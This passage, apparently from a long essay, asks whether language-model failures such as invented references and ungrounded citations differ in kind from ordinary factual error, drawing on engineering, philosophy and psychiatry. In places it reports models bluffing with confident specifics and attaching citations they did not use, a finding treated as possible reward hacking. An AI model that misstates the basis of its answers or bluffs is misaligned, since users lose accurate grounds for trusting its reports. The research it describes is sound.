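# When a language model's failure is a new kind of failure and not just more factual error

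## Factual error in language models and what it would mean for it to get worse

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, write software and operate other programs. Some of the output is false, as when a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle or cites a court case that does not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, describes systems that match specialists on graduate-level science questions but still sometimes give false information.

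Developers mostly treat language models' mistakes as factual errors to count and reduce. Some writers think that some of these mistakes are a different kind of failure. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their weirdness, not in their frequency or severity. The opposing view is that a strange error is still an error, perhaps a bigger or more confident one. Judging between these views requires knowing what an ordinary factual error is and what it would look like if it simply got worse.

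### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary, it estimates the probability that the token comes next in the text it has been given. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs.

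The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal settings, called weights, to give higher probability to the words that come next in the text. Post-training then rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on human raters' preferences or, for outputs such as sums and code, on checks by a program.

After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After a question about an obscure person's birthday it spreads over many dates, and every one of them makes a fluent sentence. In May 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts brought 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Models seldom miss Einstein's birthday,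 which their training text repeats many times, but the steps that produce the right date for Einstein are the same steps that produced three wrong ones for Kalai. (Even training text without a single error would leave such a model producing some, as Kalai and colleagues prove.)

Two additions can make a correct answer more likely. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Writing out steps can help a good deal. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the related reasoning model R1 spelled the name out letter by letter and arrived at 1. Both additions work by giving the model better text to continue. The model still generates text in the same way, with no separate step that checks a finished sentence against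 the facts.

### Error, hallucination, calibration, abstention, grounding

A factual error is a false statement presented as true. A chatbot that writes a story in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo has made no factual error, because it does not present the story as true.

"Hallucination" is the field's loose term for plausible output that is false or unsupported, which are two different faults. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word came to cover both. Machine translation researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Later, as people asked models questions without supplying a document, it came to mean content that is false about the world. A sentence can be a hallucination in one sense and not the other.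 Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, someone asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no address. The reply is correct about the world, but it is a hallucination in the earlier sense because the passage does not support it.

Definitions of the subtypes also vary. In the summarization literature, an "extrinsic" hallucination is a claim that cannot be verified from the source, while Kalai and colleagues use the term for one that contradicts the training data or external reality.

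Liu and colleagues propose to end the confusion by requiring anyone who uses the word "hallucination" to name a reference. One specifies a reference world W (a document, a database, the real world), the part of W available to the model, and a policy P for sources that conflict. One then splits the output y, given in reply to an input x, into a set of separate claims C(y) and marks each claim c true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if some c in C(y) has T(x, c) = false, where T is the marking that follows from W and P. This definition makes the term much clearer, but it has two drawbacks. A claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts will normally be marked unknown, so the definition excludes much of what summarization researchers meant by the word. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it treats an output with one wrong date the same as an output with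 forty invented claims.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that guesses people's birthdays at random and puts its chance of being right at 1 in 365 is perfectly calibrated but almost always wrong.

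Abstention means declining to answer, or replying "I don't know". The scoring determines when abstaining is the better choice. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering gains a model half a point on average if it is 95% sure and loses it a whole point if it is 80% sure. Under the usual marking, wrong answers lose no points, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

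An answer is grounded if it actually depends on the evidence given for it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. Suppose a model answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have drawn the answer from that document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its training alone and then attached the nearest supporting document. In the second case, the answer is true and the citation is correct, but the answer is not grounded in the document.

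### Failure modes

Reliability engineers use the term "failure mode" for a distinct way in which equipment can fail. The standard example, used in IEEE's *Failure Mode*, is the capacitor, an electronic part that can fail open, fail short or drift from its rated value. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) distinguishes the mode (how the failure is observed) from its cause (the underlying defect or process) and its effect (the consequences for the equipment).

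A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire shows the difference between a failure's mode, cause and effect. The mode is the silence. The cause may be a flat battery, a corroded contact or paint over the vent. The effect is that a family sleeps through the fire. An alarm that goes off when someone burns toast fails in a different mode, although dust inside the casing can cause either failure.

When a chatbot cites a scientific paper that does not exist, the failure mode is the fabricated reference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers two causes, which may act together: the model cannot retrieve the fact, and training rewarded it for answering instead of abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate these causes experimentally by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. One possible effect is that a lawyer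 files the reference in court. Finding a new cause or a worse effect would not make the fabricated reference a new failure mode.

The Department of Defense also defines criticality, which combines the consequences of a failure mode with its frequency. A mode that becomes more common or more dangerous ranks higher but remains the same mode. The standard fits language models imperfectly, since it expressly excludes software and its definition of a failure mode includes some of the impact on equipment. Still, it is useful to ask how a model fails before asking how often or how badly.

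### Four ways for a factual error to get worse

British and American negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812, on 24 December 1814. Suppose a chatbot dates the signing to 1815, the year the United States ratified the treaty.

The error can become more frequent without any single wrong answer being worse than before. For example, one user in a hundred might have gotten the wrong answer 1815 last month, and thirty in a hundred might get it after an update.

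A factual error can also get worse by moving further from the truth. If a chatbot dates the 1814 Treaty of Ghent to 1815, it is off by a year, and if it says 1841, it is off by twenty-seven. A worse answer might add France to the signatories. Worse still, the chatbot might describe a Second Treaty of Ghent, signed in 1841 by Belgium and Portugal to settle river tolls, and cite a monograph by a nonexistent historian and a shelf mark for a document the archive doesn't hold. That error can't be measured in years, because a treaty that doesn't exist has no true date. One can count false claims instead. The first answer contains one and the last perhaps a dozen, so by that measure the invented treaty is only more factual error. Whether the count captures everything that changed between those answers is open to argument.

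A third scale measures how confidently the model states an error. An answer might go from "probably 1815" to "1815" to "3 March 1815". Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when the evidence supported only "sometime in autumn". The invented monograph and shelf mark also make an answer seem more confident, because readers take a precise source as a sign of assurance. However, an answer's tone is separate from the probabilities inside the model, and neither settles whether the answer is true.

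Finally, harm depends largely on where the answer is used. The wrong date loses someone a point in a pub quiz or a mark in an exam. The invented treaty, in a brief about navigation rights, could lose a client the case. Harm need not be proportional to how far the answer is from the truth. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) lists the airline chatbot that misinformed a customer about Air Canada's bereavement fares, a modest misstatement of a company rule that led to a legal ruling.

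A failure differs in kind from factual error only if no change in rate, distance, confidence or harm would produce or remove it. Otherwise, it is factual error further along one of these four scales.

Many proposed contrasts do badly by this standard. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "mistake" with "hallucination" in a table and says that hallucinations often come with high confidence, are harder to detect and do more damage. Confidence and damage are two of the four scales, and difficulty of detection is also a matter of degree. The paper's example is more promising: "pritn" typed for "print" is a mistake, while a call to a function that the software library does not contain is a hallucination. But the example does not separate hallucination from factual error, because presenting an invented function as real is plainly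 a factual error and the misspelling is not.

Schneier and Sanders have a better case. They argue that human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and tend to come with an admission of ignorance. The language models of early 2025, which they describe, made mistakes scattered across topics, with the same confidence as when they were right. A model might be as likely to make a calculus error as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The confidence is again one of the four scales. The scatter is not, because it is a property of a collection of errors rather than of any single error. But the scatter distinguishes models from people, and does not show whether any one model fails in two different ways. Schneier and Sanders also grant that some of the oddness is human, since rewording a question changes survey respondents' answers too. A stronger candidate for a new kind of failure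 is the mirage effect, in which a model confidently describes an image that nobody supplied.

### New, and different in kind

Calling an error new is easier than showing that it is a different kind of failure, and writers sometimes treat the two claims as the same. Shao calls AI hallucination a new form of inaccuracy, different from human misinformation because it arises from word prediction, without belief or intent to deceive. This distinguishes hallucination by its cause and the kind of author. The falsehood itself may be of a familiar sort, and Shao's definition of misinformation, content that contradicts the best available evidence, covers both.

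A failure can be new without being different in kind. A model that gives the wrong score for last night's match has made an ordinary factual error, even though nobody could have made that error a week ago. A failure can also be different in kind without being new. Students cited books they had not opened long before language models existed, so citation without grounding is an old failure, whether or not it differs in kind from factual error. Similarly, field reports can reveal failure modes that a machine's designers had thought improbable. The equipment could fail that way from the start, but the failures came to light only once somebody kept records.

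### What hangs on the answer

Work that reduces factual error should also reduce a troubling failure if that failure is just an extreme form of factual error, but it may not if the failure is of a different kind. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) provide a test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions with five retrieved passages each and required a citation for every sentence. Then they copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After they added the four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

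Citations followed the planted words in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web. Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three models that other teams had developed from this one by rewarding correct final answers. None did better overall and one did slightly worse, so rewarding correct answers did not noticeably improve the citations. However, the study could only detect changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement, and all the models were small. The test also catches only citations that a few matching words can redirect, which is an indirect sign of missing grounding.

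Abstaining can also lower a model's error rate without correcting the underlying mistake. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is operating a web page but whose internal picture of the page lacks the "Submit" button. If the model is well calibrated, it reports that it is unsure how to proceed instead of making a false statement. Its error rate drops, but the form remains unsent and its picture of the page is as wrong as before.

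These failures also require different checks to detect. A fact-checker who compares statements with the world can catch 1815, 1841 and the Second Treaty of Ghent, given enough time, but would pass the answer about Heath Ledger, because Ledger did play the Joker. Checking whether the cited passage supports the answer catches the cartoon case. It misses the Berlin case, in which the document supports the statement but the model never used it. Wallat and colleagues point out that grounded and ungrounded answers can be worded identically. To tell them apart, someone has to alter or remove the document and see whether the answer changes.

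## What makes one failure different in kind from another, and how to test for it

A change in degree can produce what looks like a new kind of thing. Cooling water from 20°C to 5°C gives colder water, but cooling it by another 15 degrees gives ice. Factual error might likewise turn into something else once it gets bad enough. This is a problem for the rule that a failure differs in kind from factual error only if no change in rate, distance, confidence or harm would produce or remove it. The philosopher Mortimer Adler worked out distinctions for cases like this in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about whether humans differ from other animals in kind or only in degree.

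### Degree, threshold and kind

Two things differ in degree if they share a property and one has more of it. Adler (2020), in the reprinted chapter *Intellect*, gives the example of two runways, one longer than the other. Two things differ in kind if one has a property that the other lacks, and that property does not come in degrees. For example, a triangle has angles and a circle has none. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, remarks that such properties tend to be formal, like being odd or prime, and that physical examples are hard to find.

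On Adler's scheme, two things differ only in degree if something intermediate could exist, even if nothing intermediate does. If every runway in a country were either 500 metres or 4 kilometres long, a visitor might take them for two kinds of thing, but they would still differ only in degree because a 2-kilometre runway could exist.

Ice and water differ in kind, since water flows and ice does not. Adler calls this difference "superficial" because an underlying difference in degree explains it. Economos puts the definition in symbols. Let P be a property that comes in degrees, c a critical value of P, and Q a property that does not come in degrees. Then x and y differ superficially in kind if P(x) is above c, P(y) is below c, and this explains why x has Q and y lacks it. For water, P is the motion of the molecules and Q is the ability to flow. "Threshold difference" is a better name, because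 such a difference can have important practical effects, such as whether a person can stand on a pond.

A difference in kind is radical if no threshold in a graded property, such as the complexity of a brain, is sufficient to explain it. Crossing such a threshold may still be necessary.

Threshold differences are easy to produce in a language model. Suppose the software always picks the most likely token, and each year is one token. The model gives 1814 a 51% probability of being the year of the Treaty of Ghent, and 1815 a 49% probability. A slight adjustment to the weights swaps the two probabilities, and the answer changes from true to false with no intermediate answer.

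Radical differences are much harder to find. Adler declines to give an example from the physical world or from any living thing below the human level, because he is fairly confident that someone would find an underlying difference in degree. Everything a language model writes comes from the same kind of arithmetic on the same weights, so a critic who demanded a radical difference could dismiss every proposed new kind of failure without examining it.

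Whether a failure that appears abruptly differs in kind from factual error depends on the scale on which it has a threshold. A failure could appear abruptly at some point in training even though no amount of extra falsehood would bring it about. It would then be a threshold difference with respect to the amount of training, but would differ in kind from factual error. If the failure appeared only because false answers had passed some critical rate or distance from the truth, it would be a threshold difference on the scale of error itself, and the comparison with ice would be exact.

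Economos raises two difficulties for the scheme. First, a difference in kind can be less impressive than it sounds, since a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Second, as the definition stands, everything differs radically from everything else, because no two objects occupy the same place at the same time. She thinks restricting which properties count would probably avoid this, but the definitions do not supply a restriction. Without one, a false answer in French would differ in kind from the same false answer in English, though nobody would call that a new failure.

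Thresholds also depend on conditions. A liquid and its vapour become more alike as they get hotter together. At the critical point, according to NIST, the US standards institute, the difference between them disappears. At high enough pressure, liquid water can turn into vapour without boiling. Similarly, a sharp gap between two behaviours of a model under one set of conditions, such as having to answer in a single sentence, might close under another.

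### Kinds as clusters with a common mechanism

Philosophers of science have asked which properties count in defining natural kinds, which are groupings such as gold or measles that seem to be more than human conventions. An older view, essentialism, held that all members of a kind share a set of defining properties. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, report that philosophers of science have largely abandoned this view because species, diseases and even chemical substances seem to lack such properties. The most prominent replacement, though contested, is Richard Boyd's account, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. A member can lack one or two of the properties and still belong.

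Gout illustrates this. The typical patient has a hot, swollen joint, a sudden attack, and a high level of uric acid in the blood, though some patients have a normal level during an attack. The formation of urate crystals in the joint links these features. Pseudogout can look the same, but its crystals consist of a calcium compound, and drugs that lower uric acid don't treat it.

Ian Hacking objected that resemblance is too loose a basis for a natural kind, since things grouped this way belong together only because "people in concert" put them there. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, replies that people have to discover the definition of a useful kind and cannot simply choose it. He traces the problem to John Locke. If chemists sorted substances by arbitrary labels, they would have no reason even to guess that the next sample would behave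 like the last, because nothing would make the two alike inside. Predictions about a kind work only if its definition is based on the causes that make its members similar.

Boyd's account gives a way to test names for model failures. If ungrounded answers are a kind in his sense, then what a researcher learns from fifty of them about when they occur and what reduces them should hold for the fifty-first. If it doesn't, the label groups failures that only look alike. The account also explains why the language of an answer doesn't make its failure a different kind. A researcher learns very little about why a date is false, or how to prevent the error, from whether it appears in French or English.

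### Borderline cases

A million grains of sand can be a heap and one grain is not, even though there is no sharp line between heaps and non-heaps. An ancient argument concludes that a million grains are not a heap either, because one grain is not a heap and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. Philosophers still disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but most agree that it does.

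Distinctions between failures will have borderline cases. Suppose a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 90% without a document and 99% after reading one. Its answer depends slightly on the document. Other answers could fall anywhere between ignoring the document entirely and being impossible without it. This continuum doesn't make grounded and ungrounded answers the same thing, just as the lack of an exact number of grains at which a heap begins doesn't make a heap the same as a single grain.

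The paradox of the heap also supports the other side. A heap and a grain differ only in degree, so a distinction can be real despite its borderline cases and still not be a difference in kind. The present dispute depends on whether degrees of grounding are also degrees of factual error. An answer halfway between grounded and ungrounded is not halfway between true and false. If the two scales are different, a failure of grounding is something other than more factual error, even if grounding is entirely a matter of degree.

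Researchers can look for six types of evidence that a failure differs in kind from factual error. Each type can also be explained without a new kind of failure, so several results with different weaknesses make a much stronger case than a single result.

### Test 1: dissociation from falsehood

The most direct evidence that a failure differs in kind from factual error is that some true answers have it and some false answers don't. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, each citing a document as support. Of these, 450 are grounded and true, 50 are grounded but false (the chatbot relied on a document that was wrong), 350 are ungrounded but true, and 150 are ungrounded and false.

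In this example, 350 answers are ungrounded but true and 50 are grounded but false, so being ungrounded is not the same as being false. The two are correlated, since 30% of ungrounded answers are false, against 10% of grounded ones. But correlated things can still be distinct, as smoking and lung cancer are.

Taken alone, this test is too easy to pass. Long-windedness passes because it also occurs in true answers and is absent from many false ones, but no one disputes that it differs in kind from factual error. The result is interesting only when people had counted the failure as factual error or had expected accuracy to fix it. Small categories also need care. If labellers make mistakes in 2% of cases, a category of ten answers may consist entirely of mislabelled ones, whereas a category of 350 does not.

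Two properties that can occur separately do not necessarily come from separate mechanisms inside the system. For decades, neuropsychologists inferred separate mechanisms from the problems of patients with brain damage. They knew that one patient was not enough. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) explains why with the example of someone with a damaged knee, who may walk normally but be unable to run, though both activities use the same knee and running merely strains it more. Two patients with opposite problems, called a double dissociation, seemed much more convincing. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes one such pair: CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The obvious explanation is that the brain handles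 the two kinds of word in different places and that each patient had lost a different one.

*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) showed that opposite deficits in reading concrete and abstract words do not require a separate component for each. Plaut produced both deficits by damaging an artificial neural network that had no such components. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, had trained the network to read 40 words, half of them concrete, such as COAT, and half abstract, such as COST. It turned a word's letters into a pattern of features representing its meaning, and then turned the meaning into sounds. Every word used two pathways. A direct pathway led from the letters to the meaning through intermediate units. A clean-up pathway ran from the meaning units to a small group of extra units and back, pulling a rough pattern towards the nearest meaning the network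 had learned.

Plaut and Shallice then deleted connections at random. After they removed 20% of the connections between the letters and the intermediate units, the network read 52.7% of the concrete words and 25.4% of the abstract ones, which matches PW's problem. When they instead removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read 28.4% of the concrete words and 42.7% of the abstract ones, which matches CAV's problem.

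The reason is that the researchers gave concrete words many more features of meaning than abstract ones. A coat, for example, has a size, a material and a use, while a cost has few such features. A rich pattern of features drives the clean-up units strongly, so clean-up can correct errors on concrete words when the direct pathway is faulty. Abstract words get little help from clean-up and depend mostly on the direct pathway. Damage to that pathway therefore affects them more, but the network still gets many of them right when clean-up is nearly gone. Moderate damage to clean-up did not affect one kind of word more than the other.

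Bullinaria accepts the result and thinks the remaining disagreement is about the word "module", because the two damaged places matter to different degrees for the two sorts of word. That seems fair, since the network had no part reserved for abstract words but was not uniform either. A double dissociation of this kind is evidence that two tasks depend unequally on parts of a system, which is weaker than evidence that each task has its own component.

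Chance can also produce this pattern. Malharin and colleagues built a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units, made 100 copies of it, and randomly deleted between 10% and 80% of the connections from letters to meaning. Most copies became worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage some became worse at concrete words, even though the damage was to the same set of connections. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and argue that they are just the two tails of a bell curve. Bullinaria adds that these chance effects fade in larger networks, where no single connection matters much, though the networks may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of intermediate units.

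Modern language models are enormous, which helps, but someone who compares dozens of them on dozens of tasks can still pick out two with opposite weaknesses. Reporting all the results, not only that pair, guards against this. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to uncover structure, and that researchers should judge each case on its merits, alongside other evidence.

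None of this changes the finding that 350 answers were true but ungrounded. Truth and grounding are therefore different properties of an answer, whatever mechanism produces it. Plaut's warning applies to the further claim that the chatbot has one mechanism for getting things right and another for using its documents.

### Test 2: a separate internal cause

That further claim needs evidence from inside the model. Researchers might, for instance, train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to show that different processes lead to the two failures. Separate causes would suggest that the failures need separate treatment even if they look identical from outside, as gout and pseudogout do.

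Different causes alone don't make different kinds of failure, whether in a language model or a silent smoke alarm. The cause matters when it comes with other differences, such as when the failure occurs, what fixes it and what else goes wrong at the same time. On Boyd's account, a kind is a cluster of properties together with the mechanism that makes them occur together.

Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention always plays some part in deciding what counts as one mechanism. All of a language model's failures come from predicting the next token, so at that level of description they share a mechanism. At the level of individual weights, hardly any two outputs are produced in exactly the same way. A researcher can therefore find one mechanism or two by choosing how finely to describe the model. Probes have a similar problem. A model's internal activity also differs between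 questions about chemistry and questions about history, but that doesn't make mistakes in the two subjects different kinds of failure. It helps to fix the level of description beforehand, preferably at a level where the mechanism predicts something that nobody has yet measured.

### Test 3: a remedy for one that leaves the other

Suppose the developer trains the hypothetical chatbot further, and it gets better at guessing but doesn't rely on its documents any more than before.

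| Invented figures, per 1,000 answers | Before | After better guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and true | 450 | 475 |
| Grounded and false | 50 | 25 |
| Ungrounded and true | 350 | 425 |
| Ungrounded and false | 150 | 75 |
| All false answers | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| All ungrounded answers | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) |

The remedy halved the number of false answers but did not change how many answers were ungrounded. If ungroundedness were only a more severe form of falsehood, removing half the false answers should have reduced it somewhat. Even a chatbot that never guessed wrong, and so gave no false answers, would still give ungrounded answers half the time.

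The improvement reduces false answers, but it leaves ungrounded answers just as common and makes them harder to notice. A fact-checker who read the 500 ungrounded answers would have rejected 150 of them before the improvement and would reject 75 afterwards. Among answers that pass a fact-check, the ungrounded share rises from about 44% to about 47%.

A remedy with the opposite effect would strengthen the case. If the developer trained the chatbot to use its documents, and the relevant documents were no more reliable than its guesses, ungroundedness might drop to 30% while falsehood stayed at 20%. Real evidence is usually less clear. For example, Khan and Bhuyan's experiment on citations could have missed a small improvement.

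A remedy can fix one failure and not another even when both are the same kind. Connecting a chatbot to a calendar program will correct many wrong weekdays but no wrong birthplaces, though both are factual errors. So the test is weak evidence if the remedy works on only one subject. It is stronger evidence if the remedy reduces factual error across subjects, as better guessing does in the table. A shared remedy also doesn't prove that two failures are the same, just as aspirin lowers the fever caused by many different infections.

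### Test 4: a different trend as models improve

If the columns of the table described last year's chatbot and this year's, the same figures would show a trend. Developers change many things at once between versions, so a trend is weaker evidence of what caused the change than the effect of a deliberate remedy. Its practical advantage is that it shows whether the failure will go away by itself as models get better.

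A failure that is simply a type of factual error can rise and fall with the overall error rate. Suppose 40 of the original 200 false answers gave a wrong date, and 20 of the 100 false answers in the new version do. Wrong dates have fallen from 4% of all answers to 2%, but they still make up a fifth of the errors, so anyone who knew how much the overall error rate had fallen could have predicted the drop.

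A departure from that pattern doesn't always indicate a new kind of failure. As models improve, they start getting Einstein's birthday right well before an obscure researcher's. Both errors are plain factual errors, but their rates diverge because one kind of question is harder, so a fair comparison needs questions of similar difficulty. Two different kinds of failure may also decline together because the same improvement, such as a larger model, helps with both. Finally, the choice of metric can make a gradual change look like a jump.

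### Test 5: a different way of being detected

A failure that no amount of fact-checking can reveal is not a factual error. Ungrounded answers are an example, because they show up only when someone changes or removes the document the model was supposed to use.

A failure differs in kind from factual error because of what the test for it measures, not because of the equipment or effort the test takes. Checking a date takes an encyclopedia, checking a sum takes a calculator, and checking a claim about Tibetan grammar takes someone who knows Tibetan, but all three checks compare a statement with the facts. An error that takes a specialist a week to find is still a factual error. A test gives stronger evidence of a new kind of failure when it measures something else, such as whether the answer depends on a document, or whether the model gives the same answer when nobody has supplied what the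 question refers to.

Even then the test can mislead, because methods of detection change. Doctors distinguish gout from pseudogout by examining joint fluid under a microscope, but the two diseases were different before microscopes existed. Likewise, if two failures show up on the same check today, the check may be too crude to tell them apart.

### Test 6: two humps or one

If a troubling failure were only an extreme form of ordinary error, there would probably be many cases in between, and a graph of all the cases would have a single hump with a long tail. Two humps with a dip between them suggest two groups.

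However, the shape of one graph is a poor guide to whether cases form separate groups. When two groups of equal size have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, their combined graph has two humps only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Real groups can therefore produce a single hump, as the heights of men and women usually do. Two humps can also appear where no groups exist, if the measurement pushes intermediate cases towards the ends of the scale.

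The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed the taxometric method to deal with this problem in psychiatry. Meehl suspected that some people carry a distinct vulnerability to schizophrenia that everyone else lacks. He called a real category of this sort a taxon. Researchers using the method examine how several measures vary together, rather than the shape of one measure's distribution.

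One of its procedures, MAXCOV, uses three signs of the supposed vulnerability, say magical thinking, odd perceptions and a lack of pleasure in company. Researchers rank people by their score for magical thinking and divide the ranking into slices. Within each slice, they calculate the covariance of the other two signs, which measures how far those signs rise and fall together. If there really are two groups, and the signs are unrelated within each group, the covariance is close to zero in the lowest slices, which contain only unaffected people, and in the highest, which contain only affected people. The covariance is higher in the middle slices because they contain both groups, and the affected people there score higher on both of the remaining signs.

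If a fraction p of the people in a slice belong to the taxon, the covariance in that slice is p(1 − p)·D₁·D₂, where D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the two groups' average scores on the two signs. If both differences are 10 points, the covariance is 0 when p is 0, 9 when p is 0.1, and 25 when p is 0.5, and it falls as p rises further. A taxon therefore produces a curve with a peak, whereas a single continuous trait produces a flatter one. Researchers use several such procedures and check whether the results agree.

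For years researchers mostly judged the curves by eye. Since 2007 they have increasingly used an index that compares the curve from the real data with curves from two sets of simulated data, one built with categories and one without. A value of 0.5 means that both sets fit equally well. Researchers take values above 0.55 as evidence of a category, values below 0.45 as evidence of a continuum, and anything in between as ambiguous.

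*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) collected 317 findings that used the index, on subjects from depression to religious fundamentalism. Of these, 75.7% favoured a continuum, 16.7% favoured a category and 7.6% were ambiguous. Psychiatric conditions were not significantly more likely to be categories than ordinary differences, such as those of personality. Six psychological candidates for a real category remained: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. Haslam and colleagues call the evidence for them slender. Most of the supporting results had only one independent replication, and the findings on pedophilia split four to three.

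The older methods leaned heavily towards finding categories, and 57.8% of the findings made without the index reported one. The change is clearest in Meehl's own subject, schizotypy, the group of traits thought to reflect vulnerability to schizophrenia. There, 29 of the 33 findings made without the index favoured a category, compared with one of the 11 made with it. Haslam and colleagues do not think the newer method is simply missing rare categories, partly because studies of patients, among whom the conditions are common, gave almost the same average index as studies of the general public (0.401 and 0.410).

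These results concern people and don't directly imply anything about language models, but they suggest that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who claims that a failure is a new kind. Psychiatrists had names, manuals and long clinical experience to support their categories, yet most of the categories that researchers tested look like parts of a continuum. The separate names "hallucination" and "confabulation" are likewise no evidence that they refer to different kinds of failure.

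A two-humped result can also come from how a researcher assembled the sample. Someone who combines hospital patients with healthy students, and leaves out everybody in between, may find a category that her sampling created. Haslam and colleagues looked for this and found no significant effect of mixed samples overall, but the risk is greater with language models because researchers write the questions. A test set that is half easy questions and half unanswerable ones could well produce two humps whatever the model is like.

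The test also cannot distinguish a threshold difference from a deeper one. A hundred buckets of water left out at temperatures ranging smoothly from −20°C to 20°C would fall into two groups, frozen and liquid. A single peak doesn't settle the question either, because two traits can each vary smoothly and still differ in kind, as height and weight do among adults.

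## Wittgenstein's distinction between a mistake and something that is not a mistake

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that some false statements are not mistakes. If he was right, and if chatbots produce statements of this sort, then some of their failures differ in kind from ordinary errors. The argument appears in *On Certainty* (1969), which his editors compiled from notebooks he kept in the year and a half before his death in April 1951.

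Wittgenstein's notes in *On Certainty* are a first draft, and he sometimes withdraws a claim a line after making it. According to P. M. S. Hacker, who produced a new edition and translation of the book (2025), the first editors also left out related passages on how people know what others think and feel. Readers are therefore unlikely to find a finished definition of "mistake" in the book.

Wittgenstein was responding to G. E. Moore, who claimed to know for certain that "here is one hand" and that the earth had existed long before his birth, among other things. Wittgenstein thought "know" was usually the wrong word for this. People don't find out that they have hands by investigating, and any evidence they could offer would be no more certain than the fact that they have them (§250). Convictions like these form the background against which people check everything else. Philosophers now call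 them hinges, because Wittgenstein compared them to the hinges on which a door turns. *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* (Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, 2024) explains that he counted hinges as part of "grammar", by which he meant all the conditions for making sense, not only the rules of syntax.

### From the planet to the hand

An astronomer says that there is a planet at a certain distance from the sun. Someone else holds up a hand and says "Here is a hand." Wittgenstein writes in §54 that at some point between the planet and the hand, a mistake "has ceased to be conceivable", and has not merely become more improbable. Otherwise people could be mistaken in every statement they ever made about physical objects. In §55 he compares that idea to the idea that everyone has miscalculated in every calculation. We call a sum wrong by comparing it with sums done correctly, and if there were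 none of those, it would be hard to say what "wrong" meant.

Wittgenstein looks at what lies beyond that point in §§70–75. He imagines having lived at one address for months, read the street name countless times and given the address to countless people. Being wrong about it would be hardly less serious than believing he was writing Chinese when he was writing German. If a friend suddenly imagined that he had long been living somewhere he had not, Wittgenstein would call this a mental disturbance, perhaps a passing one, and not a mistake. He then asks what the difference is, and in §74 he tentatively suggests that a mistake has a ground as well as a cause, meaning roughly that it fits in with what the person knows correctly.

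In §647 he puts the same contrast in terms of a language-game, his name for an activity together with the words people use in it. He distinguishes a mistake that has a place prepared for it in the game from a "complete irregularity that happens as an exception". Forgetting to carry the one has a place in school arithmetic. Teachers know how it happens, and the pupil can see it once someone points it out. A pupil who answers every sum with the name of a bird is an example of the irregularity.

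Wittgenstein never sets the argument out step by step, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. A false statement is a mistake only if it fits in with things the speaker gets right (§74).
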